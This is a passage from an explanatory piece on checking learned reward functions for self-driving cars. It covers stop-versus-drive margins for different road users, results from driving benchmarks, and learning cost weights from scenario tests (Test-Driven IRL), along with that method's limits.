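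A bad score can be equally misleading about the reward. When a car in Fail2Drive ignores a crocodile because its perception software hasn't detected it, the test doesn't show how the planner values animals. In another scene, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road. TransFuser++ detected a vehicle there but planned to continue at full speed, so its decision was at fault. PlanT 2.0's score in these scenes fell by 69.5%, and undetected objects can't explain the drop because the simulator gives it the exact position of every object. Neither failure can be traced to a learned reward, because neither model used a separate one to choose between trajectories.

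### Testing the reward by itself

To test the reward directly, an engineer can skip the rest of the system. The engineer fixes two trajectories, one that stops and one that drives on, and gives the reward the correct position and label of whatever is in the road. The difference between the two scores is the margin for stopping:

margin = R(stop) − R(drive on)

If the margin is positive, the reward favours stopping. The engineer then changes only the road user, for example from an adult to a child, a wheelchair user or a dog, and calculates the margin again. The engineer also tests a plastic bag and an empty road as controls, because a reward that always favoured stopping would otherwise pass the test.

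The earlier braking example shows what such a test could find. Suppose that drivers stopped for 1,000 adults on foot, ten wheelchair users and one lone dog, and never met a lone deer or had to stop for a bag. Each has its own feature, and the learned penalties, as calculated before, are 6.09 for adults on foot, 2.24 for wheelchair users, 0.60 for the dog, and 0 for both the deer and the bag. The table shows the margins for a short delay with a penalty of 1 and a longer one with a penalty of 3.

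| In the road | Margin, short delay | Margin, longer delay |
|---|---|---|
| Adult on foot | 5.09 | 3.09 |
| Wheelchair user | 1.24 | −0.76 |
| Dog | −0.40 | −2.40 |
| Deer | −1.00 | −3.00 |
| Plastic bag | −1.00 | −3.00 |

With the short delay, the reward correctly favours stopping for the wheelchair user. With the longer delay, it favours driving on, though it still favours stopping for an adult on foot. The margins for the deer are the same as those for the bag. If the car had a filter that discarded every trajectory leading to a collision, it would stop in all five cases, so a driving test would not reveal these differences.

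Varying the delay works like the narrowing road in Bulat and colleagues' tests, which gradually changed one measurement to find the point at which each system changed its behaviour. For a reward, that point shows how much delay it trades for protecting each road user. The engineer should compare these points within one reward, or as multiples of the same delay, because multiplying every weight by ten changes all the margins without changing any decision.

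Two tests come close to this for whole systems. Fail2Drive replaces a pedestrian with an animal, and Bulat and colleagues placed 14 objects equally far into the lane, leaving about 8 metres free. Six driving systems drove past 12 of the objects without trouble in every run. But the learned model TFv6 did not drive past a vending machine or a plastic chair in two of three runs with each, although it had the same amount of room. The objects included a dog house but no people or animals.

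If a reward uses a list of features, an engineer may be able to change the road user just by changing a label. DriveIRL's reward doesn't distinguish between road users at the same position and speed, so the margin would be the same for a deer and an adult if perception reported both. If a reward uses camera images, the engineer has to render a new image, which may also change the road user's size, shape or shadow, and the reward could respond to any of these.

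Testing the reward separately shows which part of the car needs fixing, though developers could object that only the whole car's behaviour matters to the person in the road. That objection is a good reason to keep system tests as well. But a filter usually acts when a collision is close, while the reward also influences how early the car slows down and how much room it leaves. A developer may also put the same reward into a car with a different filter.

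A reward can rank stopping first in every matched scene and still permit too much risk, which Knox and colleagues' sanity checks test for. It can also rank the options correctly for the wrong reason, which explanation tests might reveal.

### Learning a reward from passed and failed tests

Engineers can use tests to learn a reward, not only to judge one. Fischer, Werling and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and BMW do this in *Test-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Scenario-Based Testing*. Car companies often already have automatic tests, and engineers adjust the cost function by hand until the car passes them. Test-Driven IRL automates this adjustment.

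Each test consists of a traffic scene and a number f that must not be negative. For example, f could be the final distance to the vehicle ahead minus the required distance. The method treats the probability of passing as

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

If f is in metres, a car that is 3 metres short gets a probability of 5%, one that just meets the requirement gets 50%, one with 3 metres to spare gets 95%, and one with 6 metres to spare gets 99.8%. Once a car passes comfortably, extra distance adds very little to the probability, so it cannot easily make up for failing another test.

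The program starts with a guess at the cost weights, runs the planner through every scene, and multiplies the resulting probabilities together. It then changes the weights at random and runs the scenes again. It keeps changes that improve the result and occasionally accepts one that makes it worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. It also gives failed tests more influence at each step, and stops when the car passes every test.

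Fischer and colleagues first tried this with two hand-written tests in simulated car-following. In one, the car had to restore a safe distance within four seconds, with a tolerance of 5 metres. In the other, it had to finish within 1 metre per second of its desired speed. Hard braking alone would satisfy the first test, but the same weights had to make the car accelerate in the second. The program found weights that passed both. In a third scene, not used in training, the car restored the safe distance after three seconds instead of five.

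The next tests were a larger set generated from simulated expert drives and a small set from drone footage of real traffic at a merging site.

| Traffic | Scenes used for learning | Passed on those scenes | Unseen scenes | Passed on unseen scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, initial weights | – | 47.5% | 20 | 55% |
| Simulated, learned weights | 20 | 100% | 20 | 100% |
| Real recordings, learned weights | 3 | 100% | 15 | 80% (24 of 30 tests) |

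The 80% result is impressive for weights learned from only six tests. Fischer and colleagues doubt that any single set of weights could pass every test, because the tests came from human drivers with different styles. The perfect result in simulation is less surprising, because the expert used the same planner and the same kind of cost function as the learner.

The method has a clear advantage over learning from recordings when road users are rare. An engineer who wants the car to stop for a lone dog can write a test for it without waiting for a driver to encounter one. Another test could require the car to drive over a plastic bag without braking hard. As with generated scenes, the engineer decides what the car should do but doesn't have to choose the weights.

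The main objection is that the learned cost function may work only on the tests it was fitted to. The unseen tests only partly address this, because they involve the same two requirements, distance and speed, behind another vehicle. None includes a pedestrian, and the vehicle ahead never reacts to the car. If the cost function had a weight for dogs but no test included a dog, changing that weight would not affect any result, so its final value would depend on the initial guess and the random changes. The car could pass every test with that weight close to zero.

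Passing a test for dogs would not show that the weight is high enough either. Suppose stopping has a delay penalty of 1 and the car is certain to hit the dog if it drives on. A penalty of 1.1 for hitting the dog makes the car stop, and the program ends its search once every test passes. With that penalty, the car would still drive on when the chance of hitting the dog was 90%, because the expected penalty, 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, is less than the delay penalty of 1. Tests with smaller chances of a collision would require a higher penalty, but someone has to choose the smallest chance that should make the car stop.

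The tests also measure the planner and its cost function together. If the planner has a constraint that prevents collisions, the car can pass a collision test no matter how much weight the cost function gives to dogs. To find out that weight, the engineer would have to switch off the constraint during training or test the cost function's margins directly.

ROSE-Drive provides some evidence that revising a system using one benchmark can also improve its driving on another. It raised AutoMoT's driving score on Fail2Drive from 74.8 to 81.3 before its designers used that benchmark to revise it, and to 87.4 afterward. The last set of revisions also raised AutoMoT's score from 44 to 52 on Longest6, a benchmark the designers had kept out of development. These averages don't show whether the system became better at avoiding pedestrians.

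A stricter check on a reward learned from tests would leave entire kinds of road user out of the fitting. Engineers could fit the reward using tests with adults and dogs, then check it on deer and wheelchair users. If each kind has its own feature, nothing learned from adults and dogs would carry over to the other two. A feature shared by people and animals would make that possible, but the designers would have to include it before the first test.
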